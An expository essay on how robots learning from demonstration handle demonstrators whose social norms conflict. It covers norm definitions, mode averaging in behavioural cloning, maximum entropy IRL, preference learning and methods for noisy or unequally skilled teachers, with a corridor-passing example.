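# Learning from demonstrators whose social norms conflict

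## Norms, demonstrations and the ways they conflict

Learning from demonstration is a family of methods for teaching a machine by example. Engineers record people doing a task and fit a program to the recordings, instead of writing rules. Each recording is called a demonstration, and it consists of a sequence of situations and the actions that a person, the demonstrator, took in them. The approach suits skills that people have but can't spell out, which include much of social behaviour. For example, few people could write down how they get past a stranger in a narrow corridor.

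People follow different rules, some of which are incompatible. For example, an imaginary service robot has to carry linen along a shared corridor and through the door at the far end. Its engineers record 100 people walking the same route. When they meet someone head on, 60 keep left and 40 keep right. At the door, some let older people through first, while others go in order of arrival.

### What makes a rule a social norm

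A social norm is a rule of conduct that members of a group follow and expect of one another, usually backed by approval or disapproval. The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri gave a stricter definition in *The Rules We Live By*, the opening chapter of her book *The Grammar of Society* (2006). Under her definition, a rule is a social norm in a population if enough members know that it exists and applies to a given type of situation, and prefer to follow it there on condition that they believe enough other people follow it ("empirical expectations") and enough other people expect them to follow it, and may reward or punish them accordingly ("normative expectations").

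The words "on condition that" distinguish social norms from habits, personal tastes and moral rules. On this account, a woman who steps back for an older man at the door is following a social norm if she would lose her reason to do so on finding that nobody else did, or that nobody thought she should. Habits and personal tastes don't depend on such a condition. People brush their teeth in the morning whether or not they expect their neighbours to. Malle, Bello and Scheutz (2019) point out in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* that many people put milk in their coffee without demanding it of each other, whereas they do demand that others queue for the coffee. Moral rules are unconditional in a different way. As Bicchieri (2014) observes in *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, "nobody else pays" is a tolerable excuse for not paying one's dues, but an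 atrocity cannot be excused by saying that others did it too.

By Bicchieri's standard, keeping left is a convention and not quite a social norm, because it needs only empirical expectations. If everyone else keeps left, a walker has every reason to do the same, even if nobody thinks of it as a duty. The line is not sharp in practice. David Lewis, whose book *Convention* (1969) set the terms of the debate, argued that conventions tend to become norms, because a person who breaks one frustrates other people's preferences as well as his own, and they will reproach him for it. Margaret Gilbert replied that this need not happen, since people could keep up a convention without ever treating it as binding. A looser definition of a norm is more practical for a robot. Malle, Bello and Scheutz count as a norm any instruction to do or not do something in a given context, provided that enough of the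 community follow it and demand it of each other. Their definition does not require sanctions, so keeping left is a norm once the people in the corridor expect it of one another.

On any of these definitions, a norm consists largely of what people believe about each other, but a camera records only what they do. Bicchieri retells the anthropologist Colin Turnbull's report on the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who mended their leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and earn a favour in return. A norm of reciprocity shaped their behaviour, but an observer would have seen hardly any reciprocity. Some norms are privately disliked by most of the people who follow them. Each person sees the others comply, mistakes compliance for approval, and keeps quiet. A demonstration of such a norm looks the same as a demonstration of one that everyone supports.

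### From recordings to a policy

Engineers usually describe the robot's problem as a Markov decision process (MDP). The version in Kasenberg and Scheutz's *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) has a set of states, a set of actions, a starting state, and a probability P(s′ | s, a) of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. It also has a discount factor γ (0 ≤ γ < 1), which makes later events count for less. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action. In the corridor, a state might record where the robot is, whether someone is coming towards it and on which side, and who reached the door first. The actions are going forward, moving left, moving right and waiting.

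A policy gives, for each state, the action to take or the probability of each action. Most versions of the MDP also include a reward function R(s, a), which gives a numerical score for taking action a in state s. A policy's worth is the expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + ..., and the best policy maximizes this expected value.

There are two main ways to learn a policy from demonstrations. Imitation learning, in its simplest form, fits the policy directly, so the robot does what people mostly did in similar states. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) first looks for a reward function that would make the recorded behaviour a good choice, then computes a policy from that reward. Researchers hope the reward captures what people wanted, so that the robot can cope in a building with a different floor plan. Kasenberg and Scheutz doubt that rewards transfer so easily, and add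 that rewards are hard for people to interpret.

Nobody behaves with perfect regularity, so a learner that works with scores also needs some way to get from scores to choices. A common one is the Bradley–Terry model. If option A has score r(A) and option B has score r(B), then

P(A preferred to B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a difference of 2 gives about 88 percent. The formula can also be used in reverse, to estimate scores from observed choices. If 60 people out of 100 choose left, the best-fitting difference between left and right is the natural logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. The result would be the same if each of the 100 people wavered and chose left six times in ten, because the formula has no term for who made each choice.

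*A General Methodology for Teaching Norms to Social Robots* (2020), by Malle, Rosen and colleagues, makes a related complaint that a plain reward function does not separate other people's personal preferences from the norms of a community. The paper represents a norm as a list of five things: the community, the context, the action, how strongly people prescribe or forbid it, and how far they comply. In this form, "left-keepers keep left in corridors" and "right-keepers keep right in corridors" are consistent. If an engineer pools everyone's recordings without labels, the community is lost and the two norms contradict each other.

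Suppose each demonstrator has their own reward function. In economics, a policy is called Pareto-optimal if no change could improve it by one person's standard without making it worse by another's. A robot that stops in the middle of the corridor whenever it sees anybody probably fails this test, since pulling over to one side would suit some people better and nobody worse. The test rules out bad policies, but often more than one policy passes.

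### Convention, priority and content

Malle, Bello and Scheutz describe a norm conflict as a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. By extension, many demonstrators' norms conflict when no single course of action complies with all the norms that the demonstrations express. Many differences in behaviour do not involve such a conflict. Malle, Bello and Scheutz note that an IRL program that watched a classroom would classify the teacher as breaking the rules, because the teacher does not behave like the pupils. Differences between settings can also look like norm conflicts. Malle, Rosen and colleagues showed people pictures from a set of eight scenes, including a library, a beach and a boardroom, and asked some of them what one is supposed to do there. They listed the ten most widely shared answers for each scene, and 70 of the 80 entries appeared for one scene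 only. A robot that left the scene out of its description of the state would find conflict nearly everywhere, mostly because of that omission.

Real conflicts differ in kind, and the corridor has room for at least three.

The split between left and right is a conflict of convention. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes the game at the centre of Lewis's analysis, in which two players each pick A or B and get 1 if they match and 0 if they do not. Neither side of the corridor is better in itself. Lewis's definition also requires everyone in the population to conform, or nearly everyone in his final version, so under this definition the 100 demonstrators together have no convention. They may be two populations, each with its own convention, such as the staff of two wings who share a corridor.

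Coordination is harder if people are attached to their own side. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Convention* (2007) analyses a game of this type with two diners and two restaurants, and the same numbers work here. Suppose a left-keeper and a right-keeper each get 2 from matching on their own favoured side, 1 from matching on the other, and 0 from a collision. "Both left" then gives the pair (2, 1) and "both right" gives (1, 2). In the even-handed equilibrium where they choose independently, each picks their favoured side two times in three, but they match only four times in nine and each can expect just 2/3. If both instead follow a single coin toss, heads for left and tails for right, each can expect 3/2, so both do better than by choosing independently. Yet always left, always right and the coin are all Pareto-optimal, and the payoffs give no basis for choosing among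 them. Still, the two walkers have a strong common interest in having some rule, and an arrow painted on the floor might be enough to establish one.

The door example may be a conflict of priority, in which people accept the same two norms but rank them differently. Most of the demonstrators might agree both that one should defer to age and that one should not push in. When the older person arrives first, both norms require the same action, so everybody does the same thing. The demonstrators act differently only when the older person arrives second, so only those recordings provide evidence of how people rank the two norms. Malle, Bello and Scheutz propose settling such cases by how strongly a community demands each norm, on a scale that for prescriptions runs from "suggested" to "required". This assumes that the community's members roughly agree on how strongly each norm is demanded.

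In 2010, Erte Xiao and Bicchieri created a priority conflict in a laboratory experiment, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Social Norms* (2011). An investor could send a fixed sum to a trustee, who could then send some money back. When both started with equal amounts, reciprocity and equality each called for sending some back, and most trustees did. When the investor started with twice as much, reciprocity still called for a return but equality called for none, and most trustees kept the money. *Social Norms* interprets this as people supporting the principle that favours them when it is unclear which one applies. This is a problem for a robot by the door, because if the young demonstrators mostly go by order of arrival, their recordings could reflect either a considered ranking of the two norms or just a wish to get through.

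In a conflict of content, one group requires what another forbids. Suppose that some people who go by order of arrival find it insulting to wave someone ahead because of age. They reject deference to age altogether rather than ranking it below fairness in queues, so they find mildly offensive a gesture that another demonstrator thinks obligatory. Ernesto Reuben and Arno Riedl (2013), also described in the encyclopedia, found a milder disagreement over content in experiments on groups paying into a common pot. Once members could punish each other, some groups enforced the rule that everyone should give the maximum, and others enforced contributions that were fair relative to what the rest gave. Outsiders who answered a survey held definite but conflicting views about these rules. Differences like these are harder to bargain over than a choice of sides, because a policy halfway between two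 such rules may satisfy nobody. For example, a robot that waves older people ahead half the time will be rude by one group's standards every time.

The recordings do not show which kind of conflict occurred. If a young man walks through a door ahead of an older woman who arrived after him, he may rank the norms differently, follow a different rule, or not have noticed her.

### One torn person, or many settled ones

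One person's norms can also conflict. A nurse may believe both in hurrying to a patient and in giving way at the door. Kasenberg and Scheutz, who study conflict within one person, observe that IRL will settle on one reward function that may be a compromise between such principles. That is not obviously wrong for one person, because the compromise is at least the nurse's own, she lives with its results, and an engineer can ask her whether the robot has got it right. But a compromise fitted to 100 people may not match anyone's view. At the head-on meeting, the average demonstrator keeps left 60 percent of the time, though there may be no individual demonstrator who does.

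More recordings would help if the problem were noise, but not if the demonstrators follow conflicting norms. Suppose that when two people meet, 60 of the 100 demonstrators always keep left and 40 always keep right. Let Q(left) and Q(right) be the total reward, immediate and later, that follows from each move. Keeping left is the uniquely best choice only if Q(left) is greater than Q(right), and keeping right only if Q(right) is greater than Q(left), so no single reward function can make both uniquely best in the same state. Setting the two equal makes every recording acceptable, but it teaches the robot that the side makes no difference, which is not how any of the 100 behaves. The same argument applies to 10,000 demonstrators. If the wider population has the same split, the larger sample reduces the standard error on the 60 percent figure from about five percentage points to half a point,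 but this only gives the robot a more precise estimate of an average that matches no individual demonstrator's behaviour.

Also recording which wing each person works in can help. The "same state" then becomes two states, and the contradiction may disappear, because the robot can keep left with people from one wing and right with people from the other. This works for conventions as long as the robot meets people one at a time and can tell who they are. It helps less at the door, where two people with opposed ideas of courtesy can be standing side by side, both watching the robot.

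Demonstrations like these raise two questions. The first is whether an agent can tell that the demonstrators disagree and recover what each of them was doing. The second is what the agent should do once it knows. Even a robot with a perfect model of all 100 people still has to go left or right when the next person comes towards it. A method called MORAL, for example, learns a reward from each demonstrator and then asks a person how to weigh the rewards, but this leaves open who that person should be.

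## What a single learned policy does with conflicting demonstrations

Suppose the engineers pool all 100 corridor recordings, leave out who made each one, and train a single policy on them. Depending on the learning method, the resulting robot can walk down the middle, always keep left, or weave from side to side.

Let −1 be the line that left-keepers walk, +1 the line that right-keepers walk, and 0 the centre of the corridor. When two people meet head on, the position is −1 in 60 recordings and +1 in 40.

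### Fitting one action to the recordings

Behavioural cloning is the usual name for the simplest form of imitation learning. Training reduces the gap between predicted and recorded actions, which engineers often measure by its square. If the program predicts a, the average squared error in the corridor is

0.6(a + 1)² + 0.4(a − 1)².

The mean squared error is smallest at the mean of the recordings, a = −0.2, so the robot walks almost down the centre, towards the person it should avoid. The error there is 0.96, compared with 1.6 for keeping left and 2.4 for keeping right. Squaring makes one large miss count for more than two misses half the size, so a path nobody took has a lower error than the one 60 people chose.

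Researchers call each separate cluster of demonstrated actions a mode, and they call it "mode averaging" when a policy fails by blending modes together. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, give an example from robot arms. An arm can often reach the same point with its joints bent in two ways, but the average of the two sets of angles may not reach it. They add that a policy that predicts a single bell curve has the same problem, because the best-fitting curve centres on the mean.

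Robots that learn to navigate seem to run into this problem. Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes*, trained several learners on about 10,000 simulated trips in which a planner steered around obstacles. The two that predict one action per situation moved smoothly but collided in 56 to 85 percent of trials, as one would expect if they averaged two detours and headed for the obstacle between them. Peng and colleagues caution that they did not trace each collision to averaging. Giving a network a list of the open passages did not help when it still predicted an action directly. It succeeded in only 26 percent of trials on familiar kinds of map and 11 percent on new ones. Their full system, which has to pick one passage before it acts, succeeded in more than 95 percent on both, though part of that gain came from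 extra training that pointed the robot towards the chosen passage.

A learner that minimizes absolute error instead of squared error returns the median, so the robot always keeps left. Between the two sides, the average error is 0.6|a + 1| + 0.4|a − 1| = 1 + 0.2a, which is smallest at a = −1. The 40 right-keepers don't affect the result, and neither would 49 out of 100. With an even split, the error is 1 everywhere between the two sides, so the centre of the corridor fits as well as either side and the outcome depends on accidents of training.

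A learner that follows the majority in each situation separately can end up with a combination of norms that no demonstrator follows. Suppose that, of 100 demonstrators, 60 keep left, 60 go through the door in order of arrival, and 60 greet whoever they pass. Each majority leaves out 40 people, so the three minorities could together include all 100 demonstrators, in which case nobody follows all three norms as the robot would.

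### Drawing a side at random

Another kind of learner predicts a probability for each action and then draws one. Trained on the pooled recordings, it goes left with probability 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. Every draw is something that people really do, so the robot no longer aims for the middle. However, getting past someone takes more than one step. If it takes ten, and the robot draws afresh at each, the probability that it keeps to one side throughout is

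0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰ ≈ 0.006,

or about 0.6 percent. On average it would change sides more than four times in a single meeting, whereas none of the 100 demonstrators changed sides at all.

This is a worst case, since it assumes that nothing in the robot's situation at one step reflects what it did before. In practice, a robot that has moved left is now where mostly left-keepers walked, so a good learner will raise the probability of moving left again. Engineers can also have the policy predict several steps at a time. The probability of keeping to one side throughout rises to 52 percent with two blocks of five steps, and the problem disappears with a single block of ten, although the robot can't react to anything during those ten steps.

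Peng and colleagues tested two learners that sample actions instead of averaging them. Both swerved much more than the averaging learners, changing heading by over 30 degrees between consecutive steps 1.5 to 3.4 times per 100 steps, compared with at most 0.22 times. They collided about as often, in 55 to 81 percent of trials, so sampling brought no clear gain in safety in that study.

Many samplers turn a random number into an action, and Datres and colleagues show that the smoothness of this conversion limits how well it can keep modes apart. If a small change in the random number can produce only a small change in the action, some numbers must produce actions between left and right. The robot will sometimes walk down the middle unless the conversion jumps sharply from one side to the other.

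### A controlled test

In *ElevateHead*, Yang (2026) tested how much the choice between averaging and sampling matters, using a simulated task in which a robot must get past an obstacle to a goal. The demonstrations contained one, two or four routes, with 400 recordings of each. Yang varied only the action head, the last part of a policy, which turns the situation into an action. Five of the heads sample, and one minimizes absolute error.

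With one route, the two types of head did about equally well. With two routes, the sampling heads' success rate was higher by 0.72 on average, with a wide 95 percent interval of 0.32 to 0.93. The absolute-error head can follow a majority, although Yang calls it an averaging head. Here there was no majority because each route had 400 recordings, so a course into the obstacle fitted the recordings as well as either detour did. The result could have been different with a 60–40 split.

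Two variations support the explanation. The gap vanished (−0.04) when Yang arranged the routes so that the path between them also reached the goal. The gap fell to 0.13 when a small shift in the starting position gave a clue about which route to take, and to −0.06 when the shift was larger.

The trend did not carry over to the other tasks. Yang tried to predict the gap from how varied the demonstrations were, but the predictions were wrong on all six datasets from robomimic, a collection of robot-manipulation demonstrations, and on two further tasks. On one of those two tasks, which involved avoiding obstacles, a squared-error head went from never succeeding to always succeeding when it chose a new action every two steps instead of every ten. This is probably because a slight drift to one side soon brings the robot to places that only one group of demonstrators visited, where the average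 is that group's own action. The test therefore shows that averaging can fail badly in a situation designed to expose the problem, but not how often robots meet such situations.

Yang's design, ElevateHead, chooses a route once, where the demonstrations branch, and then keeps to it. On a simulated kitchen task that Yang had not used in designing it, ElevateHead completed all four subtasks in 45 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for the strongest rival. Keeping to one route is a weakness when something blocks it. ElevateHead and the other sampling heads succeeded in only 33 to 48 percent of attempts when Yang put an unexpected wall across the chosen route. In the corridor, a person who steps to the same side as the robot would block its route in the same way.

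### Matching the crowd's average

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward instead of copying actions, so one might hope that it would find something more sensible than an average. The best-known version is the one that Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) introduced in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. It describes each path ζ by a list of feature counts f(ζ), such as the number of steps taken on the left, and gives the path the reward θ·f(ζ), where θ is a list of weights. In a world where each action has one certain result, the model assigns path ζ the probability

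P(ζ) = exp(θ·f(ζ)) / Z(θ),

where Z(θ) is the sum of exp(θ·f) over all possible paths. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and higher rewards make a path exponentially more likely.

To find the weights, the method maximizes the probability of the recordings. With N recorded paths whose average feature count is f̄, the average log-probability is

L(θ) = θ·f̄ − log Z(θ).

The derivative of the first term is f̄. The derivative of log Z(θ) is the sum of f(ζ)exp(θ·f(ζ))/Z(θ) over all paths, which is the model's expected feature count. At the best θ the two derivatives cancel, so the model's expected feature count equals f̄. Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, write out the case of N people with different private rewards, where f̄ is the average over all of them. The recordings affect the calculation only through f̄, so two crowds with the same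 average lead to the same learned reward, however much the people within them disagree.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from this condition rather than deriving it. They look for the most random policy whose feature counts match the demonstrations, and the weights θ are the penalties for failing to match. Matching is attractive, they explain, because if a demonstrator's true reward is a weighted sum of the features, a policy with the same feature counts earns the same reward, whatever the weights are.

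That guarantee is much weaker when the demonstrations come from a crowd. By any one person's standard, the robot does only as well as the average demonstrator. Suppose a left-keeper gives one point for each step on the left. Her own ten-step walk scores ten, and the robot's scores six. A right-keeper who counts steps on the right gives the robot four.

The robot's behavior also depends heavily on the choice of features. If the only feature is the number of steps on the left, the average is six out of ten. Sixty people who always keep left and 40 who always keep right produce that average, but so does a robot that chooses a side at random at each step, going left with probability 0.6. The method selects the robot's policy because it is more random. The weight on left is the same 0.41 that the Bradley–Terry model gives for a 60–40 split, and the robot hardly ever keeps to one side. Adding a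 second feature that counts changes of side fixes this. No demonstrator changed sides, so the weight on changes falls without limit, and the robot ends up going left all the way with probability 0.6 or right all the way with probability 0.4. If the engineers recorded only the average position, in a corridor with lanes at −1, 0 and +1, the robot would spend about a third of its time in the middle lane, even though no demonstrator walked there.

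Engineers may also discard the probabilities and plan the path with the highest reward. Under the first set of features, the robot then always goes left if left has any positive weight. The method treats departures from the best path as random mistakes, so it counts the right-keepers as people who meant to keep left and often failed.

These effects need not appear when the demonstrators broadly agree. Ziebart and colleagues pooled more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 Pittsburgh taxi drivers to learn what they called a "collective utility function". On trips held back for testing, the learned model's most likely route matched the driver's actual route for 79 percent of the distance, compared with 72 percent for a model that picked the fastest route. Taxi drivers mostly want to reach the destination quickly and without awkward turns, so a shared reward is a reasonable approximation for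 them.

### Learning a score from choices

Many AI systems learn from comparisons, in which people see two options and say which they prefer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, fits a score to these answers with the Bradley–Terry model and then trains the system to score highly. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) studies what the score means when the answers depend on hidden context, meaning anything that affects people's answers but that the learner does not see, such as who is answering.

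They proved that the learned score puts the options in order of their Borda count, which is the average probability that an option wins a comparison with another option. (The name comes from a voting rule that people also use on purpose.) The proof assumes unlimited data, with every pair of options equally likely to come up. Apart from a small correction that keeps the scores finite, the best-fitting scores û satisfy the following equation for every option a:

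Σ σ(û(a) − û(c)) = Σ p(a, c),

where both sums run over the other options c, σ is the Bradley–Terry formula applied to a difference in scores, and p(a, c) is the share of people who choose a over c. On the left are the wins that the model predicts for a, and on the right the wins that a actually had. Now suppose that a had more wins than b but received a score no higher than b's. The model would then predict no more wins for a than for b, which contradicts the equation. So the option with more wins always has the higher score.

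Borda count doesn't measure how strongly people prefer one option to another. Suppose option A is to go through a door in order of arrival, and option B is to let older people go first. Sixty people mildly prefer A, by 1 unit each. The other 40, some of whom are unsteady on their feet, prefer B by 3 units each. If the units are comparable between people, B is better overall, because the second group gains 120 units and the first group loses 60. But if each person only names the option they prefer, A wins 60 percent of the comparisons, so it gets the higher score and the robot goes by order of arrival.

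This result depends on people answering without noise. Suppose instead that each person's answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. People who prefer A by 1 unit would choose it 73 percent of the time, while those who prefer B by 3 would choose B 95 percent of the time. A would then win only 46 percent of the comparisons, and B would get the higher score. How consistently people choose therefore gives some information about how strongly they feel. But people who follow a norm strictly make the same choice every time, whether they care about it a little or a lot.

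Other options on the list can change the result too. Suppose 60 people rank three options A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. If A and B are the only options compared, A wins 60 to 40. Adding C puts B ahead, with 140 wins across all the pairwise comparisons to A's 120, because all 100 people prefer B to C and only 60 prefer A to C.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method that learns only from such choices can always rank the options by average benefit, even with unlimited data. Ignoring how strongly people prefer an option does harm in their main example, where a college-admissions chatbot learns from mostly well-off students to leave out information about a grant that poorer students badly need. But they are less sure that average benefit is the right target, and warn that a system that caters to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

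One proposed method, distributional preference learning, estimates a range of scores for each option instead of a single number. One version gives each option a bell curve with its own mean and variance. A wide curve is a sign that something hidden affects how people judge that option. A test of the method used chatbot comparisons in which raters had judged half the pairs by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The visible text explained 89% of the variation in the helpfulness half and 77% in the harmlessness half, but only 53% when the two halves were combined without labels.

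The width of the curve can also guide decisions. An ordinary score trained on the combined data rated the harmful answer higher for 25 percent of a set of prompts designed to trick chatbots. Judging each answer by the low end of its estimated range cut this to 13 percent in the better version, while accuracy on helpfulness fell only from 68 to 66 percent. Using the full range instead gave no such benefit.

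For the corridor, engineers could at least tell from a wide range of scores that a single score leaves out information, but not who disagrees with whom. Siththaranjan and colleagues also count a person's own random errors as hidden context, so the range could be wide because 100 people each waver or because two camps consistently disagree.

### When averaging is harmless

Averaging does no harm if both groups of demonstrators would accept an action between their own. If some leave 50 centimetres when they pass a stranger and others leave 90, a robot that leaves 70 will probably bother nobody. And if all the demonstrators mean to show the same action, as Sagheb and Losey (2025) assume in *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning*, averaging is the right way to cancel out errors that fall evenly on either side of it.

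Demonstrations in common robot benchmarks seem mostly not to split into separate modes, or distinct ways of acting in the same situation. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) used 28 benchmarks to compare regression, which predicts one action per situation, with policies that sample. The sampling policies were more than 5 percent better on only a handful of tasks, which required high precision. When policies trained to sample used the average of 64 draws instead, success fell by two to four percentage points on the three tasks tested, which would be surprising if the draws had fallen into clearly separate modes. A policy can fail to learn a split that its data contain, but Datres and colleagues looked for separate modes in the demonstrations themselves and found few in standard simulated benchmarks. Both results concern tasks such as pushing a block or hanging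 up a tool, where nobody minds which way the robot does it, so they offer little reassurance about demonstrators whose norms conflict.

Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that scores learned from comparisons rank options by average benefit if people's deviations from the average are independent across options and follow the same, reasonably regular distribution for each. Norm conflicts tend to violate the independence condition, because someone who rates one side's rule unusually high will often rate the other side's unusually low.

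In the corridor, squared error is the dangerous choice because it puts the robot in the middle, the one place neither group wants it. Minimizing absolute error gives no weight to 40 people's preference, which may be tolerable when the norm is only a convention. If the people the robot meets keep to their own sides in the same 60–40 split, a robot that always keeps left agrees with 60 percent of them. One that picks a side at random for each meeting, with the same 60–40 odds, agrees with 52 percent and is harder to predict. At the door, a robot that always follows the majority's rule seems rude to the minority every time the two rules differ. A score learned from comparisons has the same fault, and it can also favor a nearly indifferent majority over people who care a lot.

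## Telling a conflict of norms from noise, skill and habit

A 60–40 split in the corridor recordings is a conflict of norms only if the people who keep right expect each other to do so. Otherwise, the split may have other causes. Some people may have gone right by mistake, perhaps because they noticed the other walker too late, and some may be clumsy at getting past others. Some may have been avoiding a wet patch that the camera missed. Others may like the right-hand side and not care what anyone else does.

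Each explanation calls for a different response. If people make random errors around the same intention, it is sensible to average their demonstrations. If they differ in skill, the robot should learn mostly from the skilled ones. If a wet patch explains the difference, it belongs in the description of the state. A private habit matters only when the robot meets the person who has it. If there are two norms, neither averaging nor weighting by skill will resolve the conflict, so somebody has to decide which rule the robot follows, and where. But a robot that treats every regularity as a norm might refuse to cross a stretch of floor just because nobody happened to walk there.

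Recording each person twice separates some of these cases. If each of the 100 people goes left 60 percent of the time, two recordings of the same person agree with probability 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If 60 people always go left and 40 always go right, the two recordings always agree. The engineers need to know who made each recording, but little else. However, a second recording can't distinguish a norm from a settled habit, a lasting lack of skill, or a fixed circumstance, such as which side of the corridor a person's office is on.

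### Teachers who share one true reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) study the case where all differences between demonstrators are noise. They borrow a comparison from the philosopher John Rawls, who thought people might share moral rules as speakers share a grammar, and depart from them through distraction, poor memory and error.

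As in maximum entropy IRL, the reward is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(s, a), with d features φ and weights w. The true weights are w*, and teacher i has weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where the noise ηᵢ is drawn independently from the same distribution for every teacher. Each teacher acts optimally for their own weights. The learner sees one recording per teacher and tries to find a policy that does well under w*, which may not exactly match any teacher's weights.

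The benchmark is the "uniform mixture", a policy that picks one teacher at random at the start of each run and imitates that teacher to the end. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that any policy that matches the recordings' average feature counts, as maximum entropy IRL does, earns almost the same true reward as the mixture, given enough teachers and long enough recordings. If no feature is larger than 1 in size and w* has length at most 1, then

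n ≥ 72 d ln(40) / (ε²(1 − γ)²)

teachers are enough to bring the difference below ε with 95 percent confidence. That can be a lot of people. With two features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 1, on a scale where the total reward can reach about 14, the formula asks for 53,000 teachers. Fewer may do in practice, since this is a guarantee for the worst case.

A short argument shows how good the mixture itself is. Let μ(π) be the expected discounted feature counts of policy π, so that its true reward is w*·μ(π). Compared with the best policy π*, teacher i's policy πᵢ loses

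w*·(μ(π*) − μ(πᵢ)) = wᵢ·(μ(π*) − μ(πᵢ)) − ηᵢ·(μ(π*) − μ(πᵢ)).

The first term on the right is never positive, because πᵢ is the best policy for the weights wᵢ. So the loss is at most the length of ηᵢ times the distance between the two lists of feature counts. If the noise on each weight is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the average length of ηᵢ is at most σ√d. The feature counts are at most 2√d/(1 − γ) apart, so the expected loss is at most 2dσ/(1 − γ), which is of order dσ.

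Noothigattu and colleagues proved a bound of the same order and gave an example in which the loss grows that fast. Recruiting more teachers does not remove this loss, because the new teachers are as noisy as the old ones.

### When the best choice can't be recovered

Even with unlimited data, a cleverer method can't always filter out the noise and do better than the mixture. Noothigattu and colleagues found a counterexample after expecting the opposite and spending a lot of effort trying to prove it.

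The example has one state and three actions. Suppose its two features are speed and courtesy at the door. Action a, waiting briefly, has the features (0.5, 0.5). Action b, pushing ahead, has (1, −δ/2), and action c, waiting for everybody, has (−δ/2, 1), where δ is positive. With δ = 1 and true weights of (1, 1), action a is the best because it earns 1, while the others earn 0.5 each.

But the teachers act on noisy weights. A teacher chooses a only if both weights are positive and neither is more than 1 + δ times the other (here, twice). Teachers who favour speed more strongly than this choose b, and those who favour courtesy more strongly than this choose c. If the noise on each weight has a standard deviation of 1, about 35 percent of teachers choose a and about 32 percent choose each of the others. A slightly smaller δ narrows the range of weights for which teachers choose a, and at some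 value exactly a third of them choose each action.

A learner that knows the features and the noise could still work out that action a is best, so the proof adds a second pair of features, using the same numbers shifted along by one action. With suitable settings, the true weights (v, v, 0, 0) make action a the best and the true weights (0, 0, v, v) make action b the best, yet in both cases a third of the teachers choose each action. Even a learner that knew the exact policies of infinitely many teachers could not tell which weights were the true ones. Noothigattu and colleagues conclude that, for any learning method, there are true weights under which it does no better than the mixture.

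Problems with a single state are easier. For these, they designed a method that looks for the weights whose predicted split between the actions best fits the observed split. They tested it on the two-feature version with 500 simulated teachers. Except at extreme settings, it found the best action every time, even when that action was less popular than the other two.

This ability to favour an unpopular action becomes a risk when the demonstrators have different norms. Suppose 20 percent of people choose a, 40 percent choose b and 40 percent choose c. With δ = 1 and the same noise as before, the best-fitting weights are equal and positive, so the method recommends a. That is correct if b and c are distortions of one shared view, but if they are the norms of two groups, the robot adopts a compromise that 80 percent of the demonstrators avoid.

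The guarantee for the mixture also becomes empty when there is no shared reward. Suppose the only feature in the corridor is +1 for left and −1 for right, and that left-keepers give it a weight of +1 and right-keepers a weight of −1. The average weight is 0.2, which nobody holds, and the standard deviation around it is about 0.98. The bound then allows a loss of 1.96/(1 − γ), but even the worst policy, always keeping right, loses only 0.4/(1 − γ) when measured with the average weight. Noothigattu and colleagues warn that their approach could produce undesirable behaviour if the teachers' values are not centred on a reasonable moral system. In the corridor, both norms are reasonable, but averaging them still doesn't give a reward worth aiming for.

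### Estimating who is skilled

Another approach allows some demonstrators to be more reliable than others. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, assume one true reward, with weights θ, and describe each demonstrator by a bias εᵢ and a precision βᵢ. Demonstrator i chooses action a with probability proportional to exp(βᵢQᵢ(s, a)), where Qᵢ is the long-run value of the action calculated with the weights θ + εᵢ. A demonstrator with a large bias pursues a goal somewhat different from the true one, and a demonstrator with low precision pursues their goal erratically. The method, IRLEED, estimates θ and all the biases and precisions together, and more precise demonstrators have more influence on θ.

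This works well when some demonstrators really are worse than others. In a small grid world with five simulated demonstrators, IRLEED earned 30 percent more reward than ordinary IRL on average. In Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft, it learned from imprecise and biased demonstrators and scored 1.28 times as much as the best of them, while the method it builds on scored only 0.68 times as much. When all the demonstrators were good, the two methods did about equally well.

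The predictions depend only on the sum θ + εᵢ. Adding any amount to θ and subtracting it from everybody's bias leaves every prediction unchanged, so the recordings alone can't separate the shared reward from personal bias. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many solutions, and that the method could even set the shared reward to zero and attribute everything to bias. To discourage this, they penalize the squared size of the biases.

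In the corridor, that penalty would work against the minority. With the earlier weights of +1 and −1, the shared weight that minimizes the average squared bias is again 0.2. Left-keepers then have a bias of 0.8 and right-keepers a bias of −1.2. The right-keepers' bias is 50 percent larger only because there are fewer of them. A robot that maximizes the shared reward keeps left. If 20 left-keepers switched to the right, the right-keepers would count as the experts instead.

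Weighting demonstrators by their precision can mislead in a similar way. Imagine a nurse who knows the customs of both wings of a building and keeps left in one and right in the other. If the recordings don't show which wing she is in, she looks erratic, so the method gives her less weight than a colleague who keeps left everywhere, even though the colleague breaks the custom in one wing.

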